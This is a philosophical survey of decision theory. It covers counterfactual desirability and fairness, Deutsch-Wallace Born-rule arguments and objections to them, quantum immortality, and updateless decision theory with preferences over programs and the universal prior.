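Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* builds on Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of a proposition, like Lewis's V(X), is a weighted average over the worlds where it is true. If worlds differ only in how the coin landed and who got the kidney, and the coin itself doesn't matter, the lottery's desirability is an average of the desirabilities of Ann's getting it and Bob's getting it, so it can never exceed both. Bradley and Stefánsson want to explain what makes some outcomes fair, rather than just label them "fair". For this they need propositions such as "if the coin had landed tails, Ann would have got the kidney". The ordinary conditional "if the coin landed tails, Ann got the kidney" is of no use to someone who knows that the coin landed heads. Jeffrey had looked for a way to include counterfactuals and thought the problem was probably unsolvable.

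Their solution is to replace single worlds with lists of worlds:

⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩

Here w is the actual world, and each wᵢ is the world that would be actual if a supposition Sᵢ were true. With the suppositions "heads" and "tails", one such list is ⟨heads and Bob, heads and Bob, tails and Ann⟩. In any allowed list, Sᵢ must be true in wᵢ. Every supposition that isn't contradictory must have at least one world available to it, and if Sᵢ is true in the actual world, the actual world must be available to Sᵢ. The main theorems use a stronger condition called centring, under which the actual world is the only one available in that case. This is why the list above has the same world in its first two places.

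When the coin lands heads, the planner's utilities form a small grid:

| | Ann would have got it on tails | Bob would have got it on tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, and Bob gets it | 12 | 10 |
| Heads, and Ann gets it | 10 | 12 |

A row is a factual proposition and a column is a counterfactual one. Each cell is a combination of the two. The agent has a probability p and a utility u for every list, and any proposition X, factual or counterfactual, is a set of lists. Its probability and desirability are

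Prob(X) = Σ p(list), Des(X) = Σ u(list) · p(list) / Prob(X),

where both sums run over the lists in X. Suppose the planner learns that the coin landed heads and Bob got the kidney, but is only 75% sure that Ann would have got it on tails. The desirability is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 10 = 11.5. Proof that the lottery was genuine would raise it to 12, although nothing else about who lived or died would change. (Bradley and Stefánsson set the average utility over all lists to zero, but this affects only the scale.)

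A theorem of Bolker's applies to sets of lists as well as sets of worlds, because both combine by "and", "or" and "not" in the same way. It shows that an agent acts as if maximising desirability if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two further axioms. The first, like Jeffrey's axiom, requires "X or Y" to rank between X and Y. The second requires preferences to fit with judgements of equal probability. The planner can satisfy these conditions, so her concern for what might have been is coherent by Jeffrey's standards. Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, also argues that the desirability of a counterfactual cannot be reduced to that of factual propositions.

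The lists assume that there is a definite fact about what would have happened under each supposition. Hajek rejects this assumption in *Contra Counterfactism*. He lists Bradley and Stefánsson among the philosophers who are committed to saying that if someone had tossed a coin 1,000 times, there is a specific number of heads that would have come up. The kidney example seems fairly safe from this objection, because the lottery's rule determines who would have got the kidney on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a more general version of their model that drops the assumption.

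### When expected utility returns

A plan has the form ⟨Y₁, …, Yₙ⟩, meaning that Y₁ would happen if S₁ were true, and so on, where exactly one of the suppositions is true. Desirability takes the form of an expected utility if, for every way of dividing up the suppositions,

Des(⟨Y₁, …, Yₙ⟩) = Σ Des(Yᵢ | Sᵢ) · Prob(Sᵢ),

where Des(Yᵢ | Sᵢ) is the desirability of Sᵢ and Yᵢ together minus that of Sᵢ alone. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given centring, this holds exactly when two conditions do. Both concern a fact X that rules out Sᵢ:

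- Prospect actualism: Des(X and Yᵢ) = Des(X). Once X is given, it doesn't matter what would have happened under Sᵢ.
- Fact-counterfact independence: Prob(X and Yᵢ) = Prob(X) · Prob(Yᵢ). What actually happens is no evidence about what would have happened under Sᵢ.

The planner violates prospect actualism, since the grid has 12 and 10 in the same row. Ordinary reasoning violates independence. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and someone opens the left one. There is a 50% chance that it is empty, and a 50% chance that opening the right one would have revealed the prize. Independence would make the chance of both 25%, but it is 50%, because if the left box is empty, the prize is in the right one.

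Caring only about what actually happens is also different from having separable preferences, though the two are easy to run together. The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability by arguing that heads and tails cannot both come up, so what happens on one should not "contaminate" a choice about the other. But imagine a planner who awards one point if Bob would get the kidney on heads and one point if he would get it on tails, whichever way the coin lands. The planner's preferences are separable, since the points simply add up, and yet half of them concern something that never happens. For this reason an equivalent set of conditions for expected utility has three parts:

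- The values of what would happen under incompatible suppositions add up.
- Once a supposition is false, it doesn't matter what would have happened under it.
- Whether a supposition is true is independent of what would happen under it.

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require maximising expected utility. The box example is probably their weaker evidence, because a follower of Savage would treat opening a box as an act, not as one of the states that the formula sums over. They accept that their result depends partly on applying the formula to every division of the possibilities. But they argue that restricting the formula to fully detailed outcomes would still fail to accommodate Allais's agent and Diamond's planner.

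Mongin and Baccelli raise a technical problem in response to a later book by Bradley that uses the same approach. Bolker's theorem usually leaves several pairs of probabilities and desirabilities that fit the same preferences. The expected utility formula may hold for one pair but not another, so it is unclear what it means for the preferences themselves to have the expected utility form. The problem goes away if desirability has no upper or lower limit. It also goes away if the theory starts from comparative beliefs as well as preferences, but many decision theorists want to derive beliefs from preferences alone.

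### Can redescription excuse any choice?

The Allais pattern becomes consistent if winning nothing after turning down a sure prize counts as a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that, with this kind of flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Distinguishing outcomes by the available alternatives can make any choices consistent. Suppose Carl takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. His preferences seem irrational because they form a cycle. The cycle disappears if "juice when tea was available" differs from "juice when coffee was available", and so on for the other drinks, because Carl has then chosen among six outcomes, none of which appears in more than one choice.

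The philosopher John Broome answers by limiting which differences count. He treats two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness is a reason to prefer one outcome to another, so the preferences of Diamond's planner are consistent. Without some further explanation, the drink Carl turned down gives him no reason to value his juice differently, so his preferences remain inconsistent.

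The philosopher James Dreier noticed a weakness in Broome's rule. There may be a good reason for a pattern of choice that isn't the reason that moved the agent, and then the agent is still irrational. An alternative rule treats two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this rule is better, though they doubt that asking people in Allais's problem whether they distinguish two ways of winning nothing would settle much.

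They also object that the usual redescription is incomplete. If missing a prize matters, someone who chose A and drew one of balls 1–10 has missed out on 500 million, so that outcome needs a new description too. One theory that treats outcomes more evenly compares each result with the gamble's average payout. That average is 139 million for B and 50 million for D, so winning nothing is more disappointing after B. The theory reproduces Allais's pattern, but it breaks the sure-thing principle, because the disappointment on ball 11 depends on what the other balls would have paid. This is a serious problem for anyone who redescribes outcomes to save the principle, which Bradley and Stefánsson do not try to do.

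Schwarz would put no limits on redescription and thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to predict demand, so it helps them to define utility over money and goods. Philosophers want a general account of how an agent should act given her goals and beliefs. Such an account should fit any behaviour, since someone's only aim could be to behave in exactly that way. On this view, even Carl maximises expected utility.

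Schwarz is right that consistency alone doesn't rule out odd desires. But a redescription has testable consequences once its utilities are fixed. Bradley and Stefánsson's agent must rank every combination of facts and counterfacts by the same axioms, so the utility of −20 that explained her choice of A over B also applies to other gambles. Suppose the chance of winning nothing in B falls from 1% to 0.5%, with the difference going to the 100 million prize. B is then worth 0.10 × 12 + 0.895 × 10 − 0.005 × 20 = 10.05, which is more than A's 10. She should now choose B, and if she still refuses, those utilities are wrong.

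## Preferences about other quantum branches

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, some preferences about what might have been are about something real. Suppose the hospital allocates its kidney with a quantum device instead of a coin. Under this interpretation, Ann gets the kidney in one branch and Bob gets it in another, and the planner can care about both branches.

### Why branching makes probability puzzling

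An electron has a property called spin, which a detector always registers as either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two. Each part of the state has a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. Amplitudes of about 0.949 and 0.316 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

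The physicist Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds view in 1957. On this view, the theory's basic equation always holds, even during measurements. By that equation, measuring the electron puts the detector and the observer into a superposition too. In one part of it the observer saw "up", and in the other the observer saw "down". The two parts quickly stop interfering with each other, a process called decoherence, and each then behaves like an ordinary world. These parts are called branches, and a branch's weight is its squared amplitude.

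*Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule* (2023) describes the puzzle of how a squared amplitude can be a probability when every result occurs on some branch. An agent who knows that both results will occur seems to have nothing to be unsure about. Even if probability does make sense here, it isn't obvious why the probabilities should be 0.9 and 0.1 rather than one half each.

The evidence for quantum mechanics also depends on how we interpret the branch weights, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). Physicists accept the theory partly because it gave a high probability to the results they went on to observe. Greaves notes that without some interpretation of the weights, an observer can conclude little more from the many-worlds view than that anything is possible. It is hard to see how any experiment could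 support such a theory.

### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed to solve the puzzle with decision theory, and the philosopher David Wallace later turned the proposal into a formal proof. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, argues that a rational agent who knows the weight of a branch must act as if it were the branch's probability. She can still assign whatever utilities she likes to the prizes. The proof relies on these axioms about her preferences:

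| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | She can rank all the available acts consistently | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Diachronic consistency | If all her future selves would prefer one follow-up to another, so does she now | Caring more about branches in which she is fatter |
| Microstate indifference | She ignores microscopic details that make no practical difference | Caring about the exact position of one air molecule |
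| Branching indifference | She doesn't mind extra branching that leaves every prize the same | Wanting as many successors as possible |
| State supervenience | She ranks acts only by the physical state they lead to | Using weights from a made-up quantum state |
| Continuity | A small enough change to two acts never reverses her preference between them | Refusing any risk of disaster, however small its weight |

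The philosopher David Albert proposed the fatness rule as a joke, suggesting that there is "more of" a person in branches where she is fatter. An agent who followed it would want her luckier selves to gain weight and her unluckier selves to diet, even though none of them would see any reason to.

Wallace also assumes that the agent can receive any prize, split a branch into parts of any weights, and erase the record of a measurement.

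The proof starts with two branches of equal weight. Game A pays a prize if a spin measurement gives "up", and game B pays the same prize if it gives "down". If the agent erases the record of the spin after either game, she ends up with the same physical state, in which branches with half the total weight contain the prize. By state supervenience, she must be indifferent between the two games with erasure. Her future selves don't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency she must also be indifferent between the games without it.

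Now suppose a game gives the prize in a branch of weight 0.9 and nothing in a branch of weight 0.1. The agent can split the first branch into nine branches of weight 0.1, all with the prize. By branching indifference, this makes the game no better or worse. Nine of the ten equally weighted branches now have the prize, so she must treat the original game like a fair ten-way draw with nine winning tickets. The rest of the proof is the usual construction of a utility function. For example, if she is indifferent between a holiday for sure and the prize in branches with a total weight of 0.6, the holiday has 0.6 times the utility of the prize, if getting nothing has utility zero.

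The axioms rule out the obvious alternative of counting branches. Suppose a measurement has two results, and the agent gets a prize worth 12 on "up". If she weights the branches equally, the game is worth 6. If she then makes a second measurement in the "up" branch, there are three branches, two of them with the prize, and the game is worth 8, even though the self who has the prize gains nothing from the second measurement.

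Ordinary decision theory has no comparable result. It requires an agent to have some probabilities, but Savage's axioms allow her to give heads a probability of 99% on an apparently fair coin. Most philosophers assume that she should match her probabilities to the objective ones when she knows them. Wallace therefore thinks that probability is, if anything, less mysterious in a branching universe.

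### Greaves's caring measure

Wallace had earlier defended the view that an agent about to branch should feel uncertain about which result she will see. Greaves rejects this. If Alice knows the full quantum state, she knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down", and that both will be continuations of her. There is no further fact for her to be unsure of. (After the split, each successor can be unsure which one she is until she looks at the detector.)

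Greaves instead takes the numbers in the Deutsch-Wallace argument to measure how much the agent cares about each future branch. In her example, Alice must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose olives are worth −10 and chocolate is worth 10. If the "down" branch has weight 0.9, signing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so she signs. If it has weight 0.1, signing is worth −8, so she doesn't. In both cases, Alice is certain about what will happen and likes chocolate equally well. The weight changes only how much each successor's outcome counts in her decision. Some decision theorists extend such caring weights from branches to all possible worlds.

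Greaves thinks this reading makes measurement neutrality, an axiom of the earlier versions of the proof, harder to justify. Measurement neutrality requires the agent to be indifferent between different ways of making the same measurement. For example, one device might produce one branch for each result, while another produces nine branches for "up" and one for "down". If Alice were unsure which result she would see, the choice of device would seem irrelevant. But if she is dividing her concern among several real successors, she might reasonably care how many there are. The axiom then assumes much of what the proof is meant to establish. In Wallace's later proof, the axiom of branching indifference likewise rules out caring about the number of successors.

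Greaves still accepts the Born rule. She thinks that counting branches makes no sense and that no other sensible rule is available, so the many-worlds theorist can take the Born rule more or less as a basic principle of rationality. In her view, the proof then shows that the principle is coherent, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted it.

### Price's objection

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, agrees that uncertainty has no place here and argues that this makes the problem worse. The philosopher Huw Price's objection has five steps:

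1. Decision theory does not restrict what an agent cares about, so long as it is real.
2. If the many-worlds view is right, all the branches are real, so she can care about how things stand across all of them together.
3. The rule of maximising the weighted sum is itself one way to rank these overall patterns.
4. An agent who ranks them differently, because she values equality between branches for instance, would sometimes act against her own preferences if she followed the rule.
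5. So rationality alone cannot require her to follow it.

Suppose Nina can choose between a gamble and a safe option before a measurement:

| | Heavy branch (weight 0.9) | Light branch (weight 0.1) | Weighted sum | Worst branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Safe option | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Nina gambles if she maximises the weighted sum, but takes the safe option if she wants the worst-off branch to do as well as possible. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same recommendation in this case, because her choice causes what happens in both branches.

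In Price's example, a shark bites off his leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy his other leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose both legs. He would accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with none. This makes the offer much less attractive, and Price says it would not help to learn that the copy was in another branch of very low weight.

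Price explains the difference by asking why people normally discount unlikely harms. Before an ordinary operation, a patient gives little thought to the version of himself who loses both legs, because that person will probably never exist. In a branching universe that person certainly will exist, and a low weight does not make the injury less real. Price concludes that Greaves owes an explanation of why weight should reduce concern. The demand is fair, but her suggestion that there is "less of" a low-weight successor doesn't obviously meet it.

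The first step doesn't seem to need its restriction to real things, because Diamond's planner cares about a lottery result that never happens. But this makes branching less special than Price suggests. If someone in a single world can value how the possible outcomes relate to each other, expected utility over prizes alone is open to challenge even without branching.

### Wallace's replies

One reply is that an agent can express much of Price's concern through her utilities. Suppose Nina thinks getting nothing is terrible and gives it a utility of −30 instead of 0. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and she takes the safe option while still following the Born rule. If the light branch had a weight of 0.01, the gamble would be worth 9.6 and she would take it.

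If Nina refused the gamble no matter how small the weight, she would violate continuity. Wallace defends continuity by arguing that no physical agent can distinguish acts with unlimited precision. But he says the axiom mainly serves to exclude infinite utilities, and that the Born rule could be extended to allow them.

Changing the utility of a prize doesn't help if Nina dislikes the gap between the branches but would not mind getting nothing in both. She would have to treat "nothing, while the other branch has 10" as a different prize from nothing in both. Wallace redescribes the reward in this way in the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a student who wants to study physics in one branch and history in the other. If the student who ends up in history would not switch to physics, Wallace says, then history chosen by a quantum process is a different reward from history chosen outright. The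 redescription keeps the theory consistent, as it does with the Allais paradox. But if every prize depended on how it came about, the agent would never face the same prize in two different acts, and the proof could not begin.

Wallace's best-known reply is that branches have no definite number. Physicists can describe the branches in more or less detail, and decoherence doesn't single out one level of detail as correct. A slightly finer description can change the count enormously while hardly affecting the total weight of the branches with a given result. Branching is also continuous, so there are no separate splits to count. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that he keeps online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it, distinguishes two versions of this reply. If branches did have a definite number, caring about it would be impractical, like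 wanting to date only people with a prime number of atoms in their bodies. Since branches have no definite number, Wallace argues, the preference is meaningless.

This is a strong argument against counting, but Nina doesn't need to count anything. Price makes the same point about a policy of giving every result that occurs a claim to be considered. Someone following that policy needs to know only which results occur, and doesn't assign them any numbers.

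A concern for the worst-off branch has a different problem, in that it gives Nina no guidance. Price remarks that whenever someone decides to do something, some of her successors do it and others fail to. Similarly, almost any act will lead to some branch of very small weight in which things go horribly wrong, so the worst branch is about equally bad whatever Nina does. She could ignore branches below a certain weight, but then weight would matter after all.

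Nina can avoid both problems if the way she cares about inequality takes weight into account. Suppose she subtracts the standard deviation, which measures how far the branches typically are from their average, from the weighted sum. For the gamble, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9²) = 3, so the gamble scores 9 − 3 = 6, while the safe option scores 7. Splitting a branch into smaller ones with the same prize doesn't change the score, and a tiny change in weight changes it only slightly.

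This rule conflicts with diachronic consistency. Suppose both branches are due to get nothing, and someone offers Nina a free prize of 10 in the light branch. Accepting it would give a weighted sum of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, lowering the score from 0 to −2, so she refuses. A successor in the light branch who cares only about that branch will want the prize, and Nina will have a reason to stop her from getting it. Wallace argues that people branch constantly, so an agent who had such conflicts with her future selves could not carry out any plan.

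However, there is no conflict if the successor still cares about inequality between the branches, because she will turn down the prize herself. Wallace's axioms exclude this case by making her later preferences depend only on the state of her own branch. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the formal proof largely correct but objects that Wallace never justifies this restriction. The objection seems right, so the proof doesn't show that Nina's unusual preferences are irrational.

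Such preferences are hard to act on. To apply her rule to everything, Nina would need to know what happened in every branch that had ever split from hers. But she could apply it to a few deliberate bets, where she knows the prizes and weights in advance. Wallace's 2005 paper treats such cases as local exceptions that leave the Born rule intact as a general guide.

The proof is more convincing against another opponent of the Born rule, whom Price imagines in *Probability in the Everett World*. She agrees that two branches have equal weight but treats them as if their weights were one third and two thirds. She therefore prefers a bet on the second branch, even if someone will erase the record of which branch won. Wallace replies that, with the erasure, both bets produce the same physical state, so she is ranking one state above itself. Price's main objection does not help her, because an agent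 who cares about the overall pattern of branches has no reason to rank identical patterns differently.

### Branches that have already split off

Nina's choice determines how her successors in both future branches will fare, but she can no longer affect branches that split off in the past. In a footnote that Price quotes, Wallace describes those earlier branches as effectively disconnected from the agent's own branch and leaves them out of the state that her acts produce.

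Greaves's reason for caring about future branches doesn't extend to these either. Alice's "up" and "down" successors are both continuations of Alice, but neither is a continuation of the other. After the split, the "up" successor may want her counterpart to do well, but only in the way she might want a sister to do well.

If her preferences are separable, this concern cancels out of her choices under causal decision theory, as Ada's concern for distant galaxies did. Under evidential decision theory it might affect her choices, because the two were the same person until recently and may still choose alike.

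Nina's preferences about inequality are not separable, so a past split can affect what she does now. Her successor in the light branch turns down a prize of 10 because her counterpart in the heavy branch has nothing. The refusal does not help the counterpart, who will never know about it. This is the levelling-down objection, an old objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It is harder to answer here than between neighbours, because the two branches can have no further dealings in which equality might matter. An agent who only wants to avoid creating inequality could accept the prize, but she would then need to explain why the timing of the split matters.

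### Chances within a single branch

Another approach tries to find objective chances without relying on an agent's preferences. According to David Lewis's Humean account, chances are part of the best summary of what actually happens. In 2022 Isaac Wilhelm applied this account to each branch separately. In a branch where long-run results match the Born rule, the chances match it too. In a branch where a certain measurement always gives "up", the chance of "up" is different, and Wilhelm thinks the people there should have different expectations.

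Franklin (2024), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, objects that nobody could follow this advice. Suppose two observers in different branches have identical histories, in which 90% of measurements have given "up". The pattern will continue in one branch, but "up" will become rare from tomorrow in the other. Wilhelm's account can give the two observers different chances because the chances depend on the whole of each branch, including its future. But today the observers are exact physical duplicates, with the same evidence and presumably the same beliefs, so neither can tell which chances to use.

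Franklin attributes the mistake to confusing probabilities along one branch with probabilities across several. The two coincide in a single world, so we usually don't need to distinguish them. Nina's choice depends on probabilities across branches, because she has to compare a gain in the heavy branch with a loss in the light one. Even if she knew the exact frequencies along one branch, she would not know how to make that comparison.

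Franklin thinks the more traditional view does better, because under it observers should expect what happens in high-weight branches, whatever frequencies they have seen so far. Everyone with the same evidence therefore gets the same advice. This doesn't answer Price's question of why weight should guide expectation or concern.

### Quantum immortality

In quantum Russian roulette, a device instantly kills the player or spares them, depending on the result of a quantum measurement. On the many-worlds view, some successor of the player always survives. Some people, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, conclude that the player should expect to survive, an idea known as quantum immortality.

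*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a 2025 preprint, presents the dispute as one about which branches an agent should count, and calls the two sides immortalists and mortalists. Immortalists count only the branches in which they have living successors, at least when considering their own experiences. Mortalists count all future branches. Suppose playing a game gives 10 in a branch of weight 0.1 and instant death in the other branch, while declining gives 7 in both. If death counts as 0, a mortalist values playing at 0.1 × 10 = 1 and declines. An immortalist leaves out the branch where she is dead, values playing at 10, and plays.

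The preprint argues that the Deutsch-Wallace proof cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes as given which outcomes count as rewards. Immortalists deny that being dead is one of them when only their own experiences are at stake. Wallace's 2005 paper objects that an immortalist would have to be indifferent between getting 10 in every branch and getting 10 in one branch while dying in the rest, although the first option seems at least as good in every branch and better in some. But an immortalist would deny that the first option is better for her in the branches where she would otherwise be dead.

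According to the preprint, mortalists who want to show that immortalists are mistaken must accept one of two unwelcome assumptions. The first is that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split, so the player has a real chance of being the one who dies. This requires facts about identity that no observation could reveal, which many supporters of the many-worlds view would rather avoid. The second is a basic rule that rational agents must care about branches in which they are dead.

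The drawbacks are real, but a mortalist can decline the game without accepting either. She can want her life to continue in as much of the future, by weight, as possible. The philosopher David Papineau similarly says that it isn't irrational to worry about what will happen to one's garden after one's death. The preprint replies that immortalists can care about gardens and bereaved relatives too, and that they exclude the dead branches only when considering their own experiences. This makes immortalism consistent, but it gives anyone who dislikes the prospect of dying for its own sake no reason to adopt it.

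To make immortalism more appealing, the preprint describes a future society that depends on a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists discover that the reactors should have destroyed the Earth many times over, and conclude that everyone is alive only because the Earth always survives in some branch. After decades of apparent safety, most people stop worrying and become immortalists. The story is psychologically plausible, but it follows only the survivors. People can get used to any danger that hasn't yet killed them, even in a world with no branches, so their calm is weak evidence that ignoring the other branches is reasonable.

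There is also a dispute about whether surviving such a game would be evidence for the many-worlds view. Papineau says it would not, because the theory guarantees that someone survives but not that the survivor is oneself. The preprint compares this to an objection to using a multiverse to explain why the physical constants permit life. According to that objection, a multiverse may make it likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. The preprint argues that people who accept the multiverse explanation, as several mortalists are inclined to, cannot easily use Papineau's reply. In any case, an agent could take her survival as strong evidence for other branches and still refuse to play again because she cares about what happens in them.

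## Preferences over programs and mathematical structures

Quantum theory supplies a weight for every branch, though people disagree about what an agent should do with it. Some decision theorists want a theory that also covers universes with completely different laws, and even structures that may exist only in mathematics. Physics supplies no weights for these. The best-known attempt is *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the essay by computer engineer Wei Dai that started updateless decision theory.

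### Choosing what a program returns

Dai imagines an AI whose decision procedure is a program, S, that takes an input X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. Any larger program that runs S on X will continue differently depending on whether S returns "launch" or "hold". The AI can compare the two outputs by working out the larger program's *execution history*, the full record of what a program does when it runs, under each.

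Dai treats the physical universe as one of these larger programs. Ada's universe might be a program that computes the motion of every particle, with her decision about the ship as one small step in it. Her choice also matters in programs that never run S but contain another procedure that always gives the same answers. The twin in the prisoner's dilemma is an example.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory more exactly. Besides the possible inputs and outputs, the agent's designer must specify:

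- a list of programs ⟨P₁, P₂, …⟩ that the agent cares about
- for each program Pᵢ, the execution histories Eᵢ that it might produce, so far as the agent or the designer knows
- a utility function U, which gives a number to every vector ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ containing one history for each program
- a "mathematical intuition", which gives the probability P_Y of each vector if S were to return Y on input X

For each input and output, the probabilities add up to 1. On receiving X, the agent works out the expected utility of every possible output,

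EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩),

and returns the output Y* for which it is greatest.

Suppose Ada cares about two programs and adds up their utilities. In P₁, which contains her, launching leads to a utility of 2 and holding to 4. P₂ contains a similar agent with the same choice, and Ada gets a utility of 10 if that agent launches and 0 if it holds. Her mathematical intuition assigns an 80% probability to the other agent launching if she launches, and 50% if she holds. Launching therefore has an expected utility of 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 and holding has 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she launches.

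The agent never revises the importance of any program in the light of X, but it can still learn from experience, as Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one at a time, asks S before each draw how likely red is, and scores the answers for accuracy. The agent cares about its average score over all 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out. Before the first draw, its best answer is 5/10. After a red ball, its input is "red", and its answer to that input affects only the runs that begin with a red ball. The next ball is red in four ninths of those runs, so its best answer is 4/9, the same as if it had updated on the first draw. The runs that begin with a white ball still count towards the average, but their scores don't depend on this answer, as they would in a problem like counterfactual mugging.

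Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once, and called this version UDT1.1. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and the agent gains 10 if the copies press different buttons. An agent who considers only what to do on seeing "1" has no reason to prefer either button unless it already knows what it would do on seeing "2". A UDT1.1 agent ranks all four policies without using any input, finds two that are worth 10, and follows one of them in both rooms.

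Execution histories include far more than the agent observes, so U can represent outside preferences. By contrast, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider AIXI, an idealised agent that learns by trial and error in an unknown environment. They let AIXI have a wider class of utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history of its interaction with the environment. Two worlds that produce the same interaction still get the same number, so such an agent would be indifferent to an unseen plague in Ada's colony. Some hypotheses also predict only the beginning of a history, and it is unclear how to interpret the missing remainder. People sometimes treat it as a chance that the agent dies.

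### Splitting preferences into weights and utilities

If an agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, Dai notes, we can split U into a weight on each program and a utility for what happens within it. Other preferences have no such split. Suppose two agents care about the number of goods in P₁ and P₂, and one maximises the sum while the other maximises the product:

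| Goods in P₁ and P₂ | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The first agent prefers (4, 0) and the second prefers (1, 1). The sum can be split into weights and utilities. If each program has a weight of one half and each good has a utility of 2, the weighted total is the number of goods.

No weighted sum of utilities for P₁ and P₂ can reproduce the product. Raising the goods in P₁ from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the product if P₂ contains one good, and adds nothing if P₂ is empty. In a weighted sum, the same change would add the same amount in both cases. The second agent's ranking of what happens in P₁ therefore depends on P₂, even if the two never interact.

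When a split into weights and utilities exists, it isn't unique. A program with weight 0.8 and utility 10 contributes 8 to the total, and so does one with weight 0.4 and utility 20. So we can't tell from an agent's choices whether she thinks a world is twice as likely or cares twice as much about it, unless she values some prize equally in every world.

Such a prize is surprisingly hard to find. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries several. Money won't do, because someone might turn down ten dollars in the event of hyperinflation without thinking hyperinflation unlikely. Pleasant experiences are better but run into trouble with Sleeping Beauty, the subject of a well-known puzzle. She wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets each waking. At each waking she can choose chocolate if the coin landed heads, or chocolate with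 an independent probability p. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If two are no better than one, she is indifferent when

½ = ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²),

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her "probability" of heads now depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. If someone is indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it with a 10% chance, their probability of hyperinflation is 10%. So the cleanest way to separate an agent's beliefs from her values relies on a separable outside preference. As Matolcsi points out, the method fails when the question is how many alien civilisations there are and the person thinks an extra planet is worth less in a universe already full of life. It also fails when the question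 is whether we live in a simulation, since the planet could appear inside or outside it.

### All of mathematics, weighted by simplicity

Dai suggests that an agent's preferences should by default cover all mathematical structures, not only programs that might be our universe. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that all of these structures exist physically, and calls the collection the Level IV multiverse. Dai's reasons are that we can't rule out that Tegmark is right, and that even if he is wrong, we may care directly about some mathematical structures that don't exist physically.

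An agent with this domain tries to "optimise" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Ada can't affect the number of primes, but what S returns on input X is also a mathematical fact, and so is whatever follows from it. She may also want the creatures in some unrun Game of Life pattern to be happy. If nothing in the pattern depends logically on her decisions and the preference is separable, it cancels out when she compares her options.

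I̶n̶f̶i̶n̶i̶t̶e̶l̶y̶ many structures also need weights that add up to something finite.

The standard choice is the *universal prior*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It weights each program by the probability of producing it with coin tosses, one per bit, as input to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight.

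This makes the usual preference for simple explanations precise. In Matolcsi's example, one hypothesis is that the sun rises every day, and another is that it rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. On 31 May, both fit the evidence equally well. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On some contrived universal machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door right now" is a very short program, so it gets a large weight. Changing the machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome, but someone about to open the door has limited evidence. Matolcsi also worries that simulators could exploit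 the universal prior.

### What the weights could mean

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four things that the weights on possible worlds might measure:

| What a world's weight measures | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| How likely it is to be the only real world | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we know nothing about how that gets decided |
| How likely the agent is to be in it, if all worlds are real | Before any observations no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
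| How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| How much the agent cares about it, if all worlds are real | It seems arbitrary which worlds the agent cares about |

Dai's main complaint is that a prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. The universal prior, for instance, depends on the choice of machine. Replying that evolution gave us a sensible prior does not solve the problem, because evolution could have done this only by something like learning from experience, and that process would need a prior of its own.

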